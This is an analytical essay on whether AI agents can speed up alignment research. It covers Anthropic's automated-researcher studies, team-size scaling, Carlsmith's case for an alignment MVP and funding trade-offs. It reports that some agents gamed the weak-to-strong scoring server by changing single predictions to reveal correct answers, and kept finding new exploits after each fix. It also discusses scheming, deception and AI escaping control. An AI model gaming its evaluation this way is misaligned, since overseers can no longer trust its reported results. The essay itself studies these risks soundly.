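The best score is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best score is 80%, a model that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5. A program can calculate this score to show whether an attempt succeeded, which makes weak-to-strong supervision an outcome-gradable problem.

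Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. They then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace and could post findings on a shared forum, exchange code with the others and send predictions to a server for scoring. After five days the agents had reached 0.97, and the work had cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The agents had some advantages. They worked a combined 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in about 110. They also started with the researchers' code. But at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid human researchers in its later study, 800 hours of human work would have cost $120,000.

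Some agents also cheated. One trick was to change a single prediction and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but they hadn't predicted any of it, and the agents found new tricks after each fix.

The winning methods worked less reliably outside the original experiment. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the half-point gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only one method and suspect their setup was too simple. They also think agents tend to exploit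 peculiarities of the models and data they work with, so a score of 0.97 on two small models may represent much less progress on the general problem.

### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, was broader. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, each in a small open model that showed it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the result with the others. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and an evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

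The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, averaged over three to five public tests. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean, which is zero if even one test shows no improvement, so a method had to do well on all of them.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% | 0.0 |
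| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests in disguise | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | – |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% | 3.5 |
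| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% | 7.4 |

The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using a variety of tests seems to have mattered. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one prompt-injection test, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test but 2% on a second, and it worsened results on a third test.

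For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents cost about $130 over that time, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

But the people could not see their results and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero after the evaluator checked the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct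 comparison.

They also ran an experiment closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after its full alignment training, closed 72%. The results are close, but Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve scores on the audit, while Anthropic's training also had to address problems the audit doesn't cover. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

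### Did the agents run out of ideas?

Progress slowed in two longer runs, which could suggest that the agents were running out of ideas. Chen and colleagues gave twelve agents a week to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. The best acceptable score reached 20% by the end of the first day and 39% by the end of the third. The agents made 112 more attempts in the last 80 hours, but none improved the best score. In a similar run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the score improved until 15 hours before the end, but more than half of the gain came in the first two hours.

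The agents' results could plateau for that long even if their ideas didn't get worse. If all 227 attempts on the larger model had been independent random draws of the same average quality, there would still be a 51% chance that the best one was among the first 115. This counts as depletion in the research equation because each record is harder to beat than the last, even if the agents had as many new ideas on the seventh day as on the first.

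The rules also limited the score. Twelve attempts on the larger model scored above the eventual winner, but the evaluator rejected each one at least partly because the model had started refusing harmless requests too often. The agents could still make the model safer by this measure, but they had not found a way to do so without making it less helpful.

Some plateaus may come from agents getting stuck. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) describes teams whose progress flattened until they discarded the records of their working sessions and started afresh. On one programming problem, a team that did this finished 15% ahead of agents that worked separately and kept their records. Continuing with the old sessions for 30 more proposals per agent gained only 1.4%. If a fresh start restores a team's progress, good ideas were still available. This may not explain Anthropic's plateaus,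 though, because each attempt in the August study's standard set-up already began in a fresh session, with only a file of notes carried over.

The late gains may also be worth less than they appear. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places on the leaderboard and tested each in a separate audit, in which an AI model invented situations to provoke the bad behaviour. On a ten-point scale where lower is safer, the worst deception method scored 8.1, the median one 5.4 and the winner 5.7, so moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top brought no measurable improvement on the audit. With only four methods tested for each failure, the team couldn't tell whether real progress had stopped or had become too slow to detect.

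### When agents settle on the same ideas

Copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, so they could duplicate each other's work more than people do. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent in one team a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting training examples, and gave the other team no directions. The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They still reached almost three times the human score, but the directed team improved faster and finished higher.

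In the August results on jailbreaks, by contrast, giving agents different starting ideas didn't help. Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents started from the same human idea, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, though by less than the margin of error.

To measure variety, both studies sorted the agents' methods into families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix, in bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular families that would be just as varied. The teams with five different ideas began at 1.9 bits, or about 3.7 families, while those with one shared idea began at 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The difference was gone after about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all teams were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

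Chen and colleagues also report that variety did not correlate with performance across the ten main runs, since it stayed roughly flat while scores rose. This is weaker evidence than the jailbreak test because they tracked the best score so far, which can never fall and would have risen whether or not variety helped.

Chance could explain the disagreement between April and August. The April comparison seems to have used one team of each kind, and nine agents that read each other's posts don't produce independent results. The August comparison had seven runs of each kind, so it deserves more weight.

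Another possibility is that variety helps only if it lasts. The April agents with assigned directions kept exploring different approaches, while the August agents abandoned theirs almost at once. The August test may therefore show only that a varied start doesn't help. How specific the directions were may also have mattered. The August agents received detailed proposals with instructions to implement them first. In development runs for the April study, a list of specific ideas written in advance worked much worse than vague directions. Nobody has tried vague directions on the August problems.

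The problems differed too. Sycophancy and jailbreaks have well-known remedies. Anthropic points out that 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used one published technique, and if that technique is the best available, agreeing on it quickly saves time. Weak-to-strong supervision had no similarly favoured technique, so early agreement was more likely to be a mistake. The August agents also used a newer model and began with a survey of earlier research, which may have made assigned directions unnecessary. None of these explanations has been tested. Researchers could start testing them by giving the April problem to the August agents, with and without assigned directions, and running each version several times.

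Five agents using the same technique don't necessarily duplicate each other's work, since they can try different data, settings and combinations. Measuring how much of the work was wasted would require testing whether two agents could have got as far in the same time.

### What sharing adds and what it costs

The August study tested how much the agents gained from reading each other's results. On sycophancy, the complete system closed 23.3% of the gap after 150 methods, and a team without the shared forum closed 17.1%. With no internet access, a team that had the literature review closed 29.4%, and a team without it closed 20.7%.

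Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the gaps between them are smaller than the differences Chen and colleagues found between repeated runs of the same system. If the gaps reflected real effects, cutting off the internet would help the agents about as much as the forum does.

Sharing also takes time and computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six sets of tasks. Teams had the same total computing budget as single agents, so each team member had less to use. On financial analysis, where agents can look into regulation, revenue and competitors separately, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, while the four kinds of team had success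 rates between 17% and 35%.

One Minecraft task was to make a wall out of a stone called diorite. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team used much of its budget on messages about work that didn't need dividing.

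This supports the idea that some tasks are naturally sequential, but the tasks tested aren't research, and results are hard to predict from one kind of task to another. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises an earlier version of the study, which used four sets of tasks. A statistical model explained 51% of the variation in performance in that version. With six sets, Kim and colleagues could explain only 37%, though they could still pick the best arrangement for 87% of new cases.

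The fixed budget also makes this a different question from crowding, because hiring four more researchers doesn't cut the first one's hours by 80%. If extra agents come with their own computing power, the team can leave them idle whenever one agent would do a task better, so it will finish no later than before.

### Choosing better experiments

A sequential task can still go faster if each experiment teaches the researcher more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight problems from AI development, including one kind of alignment work, making models resist adversarial prompts. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem,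 and used the best human attempt as the standard.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. On average, it could match in about 17 hours of computing what the best expert achieved in 40. The 2.3 figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months.

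This efficiency gain is more relevant to serial steps than a larger number of agents. The experiments ran one at a time, so it shortened the whole sequence. Jaffe and Sherburn warn against treating extra chips as a substitute for a longer run, because extra chips allow more experiments in each round but not more rounds of learning.

The models did not outperform people by inventing new kinds of method. An AI reviewer examined 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. It found none among the human submissions either, 72% of which combined published techniques. So the test provides little evidence about how well AI models or people can do the conceptual work that Soares thinks will take longest. The models' advantage also roughly halved when they had no automatic score to guide them, though that trial covered only four problems.

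### Why these studies don't measure crowding

In the standard equation, nine agents working for t hours contribute 9^λ × t to progress. Both April teams had nine agents, so 9^λ was the same for both. An easier problem with worse crowding could have produced identical results.

Wen and colleagues plot progress against the total hours worked by all the agents. Nine agents working for ten hours therefore appear at the same point as one agent working for 90, so the graph can't show which would have got further. Chen and colleagues mostly plot progress against the number of methods tried, which has the same problem. Their main teams all had five agents, and their week-long runs, which had twelve, also used different models, more chips and a different score.

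Trammell has called for tests with larger and larger teams, and some studies outside alignment have run similar tests. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one, two, four and eight agents, with one chip per agent, up to 72 hours on 30 machine-learning contests. The table shows the average percentage of human contestants that each size of team would have beaten.

| Team | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
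|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 agents | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 agents | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 agents, no shared results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents got as far in 3 hours as one agent did in 24. Four times as many agents therefore worked eight times as fast, which gives a λ of 1.5, the opposite of crowding. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a single agent tends to get stuck improving one kind of solution, while a team keeps working on several. The scores have standard errors of nearly four points, so the true λ could easily be 1. Going from four agents to eight added almost nothing after the first few hours, so one value of λ clearly doesn't describe both increases.

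The last row suggests that sharing is valuable. Eight agents that started every attempt from scratch did well early but finished barely ahead of a single agent. But these agents also couldn't build on their own earlier attempts, so the comparison can't separate the value of sharing from the value of memory.

Two other studies vary team size without measuring λ. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 100 agents did better in teams of intermediate size than in one large team or working alone. This result helps with organising 100 agents but doesn't show how much the second 50 added. *AutoScientists* (2026) compares teams of two, four and nine agents and finds that the best size depends on the task. Its 3.25-fold speed-up from two agents to nine is a projection that assumes perfectly parallel work.

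### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure λ on the problem from the April study. They would give teams of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 agents five days each, with one chip per agent, and record when each team first recovered 40%, 60% and 80% of the performance gap. Comparing how long the teams took to reach the same scores would largely remove the effect of depletion.

Suppose the team of nine takes 12 hours to reach 40%. That result alone is consistent with no crowding, with a λ of 0.5, or with eight hours of serial steps plus 36 hours of work that the agents can divide perfectly. The other teams would show which is right:

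| Agents | No crowding (λ = 1) | λ = 0.5 | Eight-hour minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 hours | 36 hours | 44 hours |
| 3 | 36 hours | 21 hours | 20 hours |
| 9 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 27 | 4 hours | 6.9 hours | 9.3 hours |
| 81 | 1.3 hours | 4 hours | 8.4 hours |

The bottom-left figure is probably impossible, because training the strong model once can take nearly two hours. So even a problem with no crowding among small teams would take some minimum time.

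Larger teams would also get more lucky scores, because they would try more methods. Suppose every method were equally good and the test had a random error of two points. The highest-scoring of 20 methods would look 3.7 points better than it was, and the highest-scoring of 180 would look 5.4 points better. A large team could seem to reach a milestone sooner through luck, which would make λ look too high. The researchers would need to confirm each milestone on fresh questions that no agent could practice on.

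They should also repeat the experiment with 27 agents sharing nine chips, which would show how much of the gain came from extra researchers and how much from extra equipment. Assigning a different direction to each agent in half of the teams would test whether the April advantage was real and whether it grows with team size. If assigned directions raised λ, they would be an easy way to make parallel research more productive.

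At the April study's price of $22 per agent per hour, running every team size once for five days would cost about $320,000. Five runs of each size would cost $1.6 million, or 1% of the grant Resolution received in 2026.

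## Whether automation can replace calendar time

An AI company could run far more agents than these experiments use. Chan and colleagues estimate that it could eventually run the equivalent of millions of expert researchers. If those agents could do 20 years of alignment research in one year, a close deadline would matter much less. Whether they could depends partly on whether they are more numerous, faster or better than human researchers, because these advantages save very different amounts of time.

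### More, faster and better researchers

Adding researchers causes crowding. If λ is 0.4, 50 times as many people work only 4.8 times as fast. Making the same people 50 times faster avoids that loss, because nobody new needs training or coordinating. It also shortens serial steps. Researchers who thought 50 times faster would finish one of the 25-year pieces in Soares's toy model in six months, if it consisted entirely of thinking.

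Better researchers save time by needing fewer attempts. They choose more informative experiments, drop bad approaches sooner, or find methods that make some steps unnecessary. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of experimental judgement, the best model matched the best human expert using less than half as much compute.

Companies often report a "productivity gain" from AI without making clear what they mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests asking how much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to do as well as it does now, or how many times larger the staff would have to be. Making everyone four times faster is worth much more than having four times as many staff.

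All these gains shrink if researchers have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for training runs. If the researchers think 50 times faster, the thinking takes less than four days, but the waiting still takes six months. The project finishes 1.96 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking would only halve the time it takes.

| Change | Speed-up with no waiting | Speed-up if half the time is waiting |
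|---|---|---|
| 50 times as many researchers (λ = 0.4) | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 times faster thinking | 50 | 2.0 |
| 50 times faster thinking and 2.3 times fewer rounds of work | 115 | 4.5 |

In this example, only better judgement shortens the waiting, because the researchers run fewer experiments.

### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland consider how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower, as a way to judge how much automation would speed up research at a company that got no extra chips. They compare three imaginary companies that work on AI capabilities and use the same total amount of computing.

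| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | All at the median of a leading AI company | Mixed, including some of the best | All at the level of the world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times faster than people. About a factor of three of that speedup comes from working around the clock.

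Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would make at least ten times as much progress as SlowCorp. If so, they argue, AutomatedCorp should make at least ten times as much progress as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why extra speed stops mattering at the speed people happen to work. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could also object that automation would add little by speeding up research, and they would be wrong if NormalCorp does outperform SlowCorp.

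The comparison allows for worse crowding in larger companies. It effectively sets λ at 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, where staff increases fivefold, and at 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, where staff increases 50-fold. Each increase makes research about three times as fast.

But the two jumps may differ in other ways. People need time to get started on a project, so they may do less than a fiftieth of a year's work in a week. SlowCorp also has 625,000 chips for each employee, and nobody designed today's research methods for that ratio. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed better ways of using its chips. SlowCorp's failure would then be partly due to the sudden change, and the comparison would overstate the value of speed.

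As a rough check, a formula from Redwood Research makes the pace of AI research proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where "labour" means the speed of the staff. AutomatedCorp's staff are 50 times faster, and their numbers add another factor of 3.2, so labour increases 160-fold. With no extra computing, research goes 16 times as fast. But Redwood Research considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would make research anywhere from about 5 to 35 times as fast, and it trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

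In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reader argued that the scarce input is experiments on models near the largest size. Researchers might never have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which was too weak for the methods to show any effect. Greenblatt replied that a company could aim for a smaller final model and run all its experiments near that size, though it would give up a little over four years of progress in algorithms. Alignment researchers don't have that choice. If a kind of deception appears only in the largest models, they have to study it in those models, unless companies agree to build smaller ones.

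Work at Anthropic provides some evidence on how strictly one slow task limits everything else. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if coding had taken half of researchers' time, and every piece of code had needed a fixed amount of other work that AI didn't speed up, they could have used at most twice as much code. Because the increase was larger, Kwa infers that code can partly replace other work, and estimates that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion, and Redwood Research guessed 1.55 in April.

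Kwa's model is much less informative about a larger increase in code. For the eightfold increase, it gives a gain of 2.75 to 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code replaces other work. For a 50-fold increase, the same assumptions would give a gain of 3.7 to 13. A training run that later work depends on is also probably harder to replace with code than a meeting is.

### Which alignment experiments are slow

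Alignment experiments can take anywhere from minutes to months. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents trained each method on a small model for about half an hour. If a researcher who thinks for eight hours between experiments of that length starts thinking 50 times faster, each round takes 40 minutes instead of eight and a half hours, a 13-fold gain. If a three-month training run followed each day of thinking, the same researcher would gain about 1%.

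Many interpretability experiments and many attempts to provoke bad behaviour in a chatbot are short because the model already exists. But Carlsmith warns that researchers might need to experiment with pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. This would happen if ordinary pre-training produced *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals. Small models could help only if they schemed for the same reasons as large ones.

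Tests of AI agents that work for days are slow for a different reason. An agent might behave well for an hour and badly on the fourth day, after it has gained access to more systems or run into a problem it can't solve honestly. Faster chips reduce the time it spends computing, but not the time it spends waiting for other programs, physical equipment or people. Researchers could start the test at day four by giving the agent a made-up record of the first three days, but a model that recognised the record as fake might behave differently.

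### Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research

*Can we safely automate alignment research* starts from the premise that making superintelligence safe may require a lot of difficult work in very little time. Human researchers are few and work slowly, so they probably won't finish in time unless AI companies hold back for a long time.

Carlsmith's next premise is that people only need to build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as top human experts, rather than solve the whole alignment problem themselves. Carlsmith calls such an AI an "alignment MVP", for minimum viable product. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would also count as an alignment MVP. So if people could eventually have solved the whole problem alone, they could also solve it by building an alignment MVP first, and probably sooner.

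Carlsmith also expects somebody to have a sufficiently capable AI before losing control, because any system able to escape human control could probably do expert alignment research. This argument doesn't establish how long they would have it, which could be two years or two weeks.

The main difficulty is getting an AI to do work of that quality safely, which is much easier if people can tell good work from bad. Some research can be measured by a score, as in Anthropic's two studies. Most science has no single score, but experiments and predictions usually expose mistakes eventually. Conceptual research has neither kind of check. For example, someone might argue that a training method will keep working on much more capable models, and for now others can only think about the argument and debate it. Philosophers have worked this way for centuries and still disagree about a great deal.

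Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first. Huge numbers of AIs doing this work could then test ways of judging conceptual research, such as having AI systems debate a claim or breaking it into parts that people can check. Their interpretability research might also show when an AI's judgement can be trusted. These steps have to happen in order, because companies can't rely on automated conceptual research until the methods for judging it work.

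The plan is most vulnerable if building the first automated expert itself requires a major conceptual advance. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't, but Soares would probably disagree. The AI might also be scheming. Carlsmith would then want to replace it as soon as possible and, until then, use it only for work that people could check very thoroughly. There may also be too few examples of excellent alignment research to train the AI on, and companies may not provide enough staff and computing power. Carlsmith therefore still considers extra time extremely valuable, especially if AI is improving quickly.

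### Mistakes that reviewers miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a plan could fail even if the AIs doing the research never sabotage it. Before a company uses each new generation of AI, someone has to combine all the evidence into an estimate of the chance that the model is scheming. This involves what the paper calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success and which people systematically misjudge.

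Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute expect AI's mistakes on these tasks to be harder to find than human researchers' mistakes. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Some will be unlike human errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Later research may also rest on arguments that no person can follow.

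A large workforce makes one of these problems worse. Copies of a model may share blind spots, so their papers can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, then reads ten papers, each of which would halve the odds on its own. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in a thousand. If all ten depend on the same unproven assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper. The chance would then still be one in three, and another thousand papers that made the same assumption wouldn't reduce it.

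Most sciences can survive long periods of error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and Einstein's work. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because the first clear test of their conclusions could be the catastrophic use of a misaligned superintelligence.

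AI companies face some of the same difficulties when they automate capabilities research. Agents cheat on coding tasks in that research too, and an agent that flatters its managers might support a bad plan for building more capable AI. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, because poor evaluation would slow capabilities research as well.

This is limited comfort because a company whose capabilities project fails usually loses money and can try again. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) compares research tasks to testing a drug. Testing the drug in a dish is safe but may reveal little about its effect on patients, while giving it to patients is informative but may kill them. Companies can test capabilities at many points between these extremes, up to selling a product and seeing whether it makes money, but alignment may have no test that is both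 reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

### Which research will speed up first

If AI speeds up capabilities research long before alignment research, automation could leave alignment researchers with less time. The January 2026 forecast *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does.

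The forecast selects five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research, and rates them from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including task length, the need for new insights and the quality of feedback. A higher score means that AI can speed up the work more easily. The weighted average is 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety.

| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
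|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Software that lets models act as agents | 7.35 |
| Controlling AI that may be misaligned | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Creating and selecting data | 6.22 |
| Supervising AI more capable than people | 4.76 | Training after pre-training | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |

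Pre-training is the exception among capabilities areas because it depends heavily on computing power. Alignment theory scores lowest, mainly because researchers can't easily verify progress and need original insights.

The author spent about a week on the forecast, considers the ratings and weights highly uncertain, and asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The ratings combine the author's judgements with those of three AI models. They leave out how well the work divides among many researchers and how much of it must wait for people, which are two of the most important questions here.

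Feedback contributes most to the gap between the averages for capabilities and safety research. Without it, they would be almost equal, at 6.0 and 5.9. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether alignment researchers can turn more of their questions into problems that can be scored reliably. Doubling the weight on computing, which favours safety research, would not quite close the original gap.

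One reader replied that feedback on capabilities will get slower. Once AI systems can handle week-long tasks, a straightforward test of a new system takes a week, and researchers who want faster answers need a shorter test. Much alignment research can continue with tasks that take minutes or hours. Alignment researchers already rely on shorter substitutes because the most direct test of whether an AI would seize power is to give it the opportunity, which was never acceptable. But they would still have to judge whether good behaviour on the short tests is strong evidence of how an AI would behave if it could seize power, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of judgement.

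The *safety tax* is the investment developers need to make to keep AI safe, on top of their investment in capabilities. It may be highest when AI is somewhat more capable than people. It could be fairly low for AI about as capable as people, because such AI would struggle to build its own power base or secretly run a leading research lab. It could fall again for much more capable systems, if developers have learned by then how to build safe ones and no longer need simple scores to judge research.

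In between, AI might be dangerous and able to speed up some fields enormously while others lag behind. Before this period, people would be automating each field at human speed, so no field would get very far ahead. Safety research could pull ahead, but capabilities research is more likely to because its results can be scored more clearly. The later fall in the tax also depends on lessons from earlier systems applying to new ones, and a new kind of AI could make many of those lessons useless.

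### What a very large workforce could achieve

Suppose a company multiplies its alignment staff by 1,000, using AI copies that are as good as its present researchers but no faster. If depletion is the only problem, the larger staff does in one year what the old staff would have done in 1,000. How much this adds to the field's knowledge depends on β. If the field started from almost nothing and has had the same staff for ten years, its knowledge rises 101-fold if β is 1, but less than fivefold if β is 3.

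If crowding is the only problem, the new staff do 32 years' work in the first year with λ at 0.5, and less than six years' work with λ at 0.25. Their pace then stays the same until someone finds better ways to divide and combine the work, which would also raise the cap in Trammell's model. The company might also get more done by running fewer, faster agents, if its hardware allows.

Most of the agents would have little useful to do on the longest chain of work, because each step has to wait for the one before it. They could try different approaches to the current step or prepare for several possible results. Faster agents would speed up any steps that consist of thinking, and better agents might find a way to avoid a long training run.

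Human review adds another serial step whenever the next piece of work depends on a person's decision. Carlsmith points out that research needn't stop for review, because people can check results as they appear and intervene only if they find a problem. But agents that work 50 times faster than people would do 100 days' worth of human work during a two-day review. If the reviewer then finds a mistake in the result the agents built on, the agents may have to discard much of that work.

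Reviewers also have limited capacity. If agents write a million papers a year, fifty people who each check 200 can cover only 1% of them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training an agent to produce a few new studies from which another agent can predict the conclusions of the whole body of research. People would then have much less to read. AI reviewers could check the rest, though they might have the same blind spots as the agents that wrote the papers. Proof-checking software avoids that problem for mathematical results, but people still have to judge whether a theorem describes a real AI system.

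Review is hardest to postpone when a company is deciding whether to let a new model help align its successor. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of models has to pass a safety assessment before it joins the research. If people need a month for each assessment, the company can approve at most 12 generations a year, however many agents it runs. It could allow larger jumps in ability between generations, but each model would then have to help align a successor much more capable than itself.

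## What each account implies for spending, teams and delay

Delaying each new generation of AI while people assess it slows capabilities research and gives alignment researchers more time. The heads of several AI companies now want governments to impose such delays. A funder could support that campaign or pay for more researchers, and the relative value of the two depends mostly on λ.

### Staff or time

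In the standard equation, a team's contribution is its staff raised to the power λ, multiplied by the years it works. A team m times as large therefore does in T years what the original team would do in m^λ × T years. Suppose a field has five years left. If λ is 1, doubling the staff is as good as having five more years. If λ is 0.5, the doubled staff do 7.1 years' work in five, so doubling is as good as having about two more years.

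| Crowding exponent (λ) | Extra years that doubling the staff is worth | Extra staff needed to match one extra year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 107% |
| One serial chain | 0 | No number is enough |

The depletion exponent, β, doesn't affect these figures, because extra researchers and extra years face the same increasingly hard problems, and heavy depletion makes both less valuable.

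Time becomes more valuable relative to staff as the deadline approaches. If one year is left, adding a second is worth as much as doubling the staff when λ is 1, quadrupling it when λ is 0.5, and multiplying it by 16 when λ is 0.25.

However, a funder can hire people directly, whereas it can only campaign for a delay. A campaign that raises the chance of a two-year delay by one percentage point adds about a week on average. With λ at 0.5, employing 1% more staff over five years adds the equivalent of about nine days. If the remaining work must be done in sequence, the extra staff add nothing, while the campaign still adds about a week.

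### How fast to spend

Crowding is a reason to spend evenly over time, as in the earlier comparison of 100 people working for ten years with 1,000 working for one year, but only if the funder knows the deadline.

Suppose a funder has a fixed budget for the next five years and thinks there is a 20% chance at the end of each year that the deadline arrives and further research becomes useless. Work planned for the fifth year has a 41% chance of happening before the deadline. If λ is 1, the funder should spend everything in the first year. If λ is 0.5, it should spend 40% in the first year and 7% in the fifth, and if λ is 0.25, 33% in the first and 10% in the fifth. So even severe crowding doesn't justify saving most of the money for later years.

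These figures are based on the assumption that more money produces useful researchers immediately, which did not happen when the NIH budget doubled. A funder who can't find good people this year should spend less than these amounts on salaries and more on computing or training.

If each step of the work depends on the one before it, someone has to start the first step now, but that step may need only a few people. The funder should keep enough money to pay for the later steps. Under all three accounts, a close deadline is a reason to start early, though not always a reason to start with a large staff.

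### One agenda or several

Crowding and depletion both favour spreading researchers across several agendas, as long as the agendas are different enough not to share the same problems. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, an agenda advances by 10 units if 100 researchers all work on it. If they split evenly among four agendas, each advances by 5 units, for a total of 20. The results are the same with λ at 1 and β at 2 if each agenda starts from almost nothing.

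Alignment may not need the largest total progress, though. Only one of the four agendas might work, with nobody knowing which. In that case, if success takes 7 units of progress, splitting up guarantees failure, while concentrating on one agenda gives a 25% chance of success. If success takes only 5 units, splitting up guarantees it. A funder therefore needs some idea of how much progress would be enough, but nobody has a good estimate for research on superintelligence.

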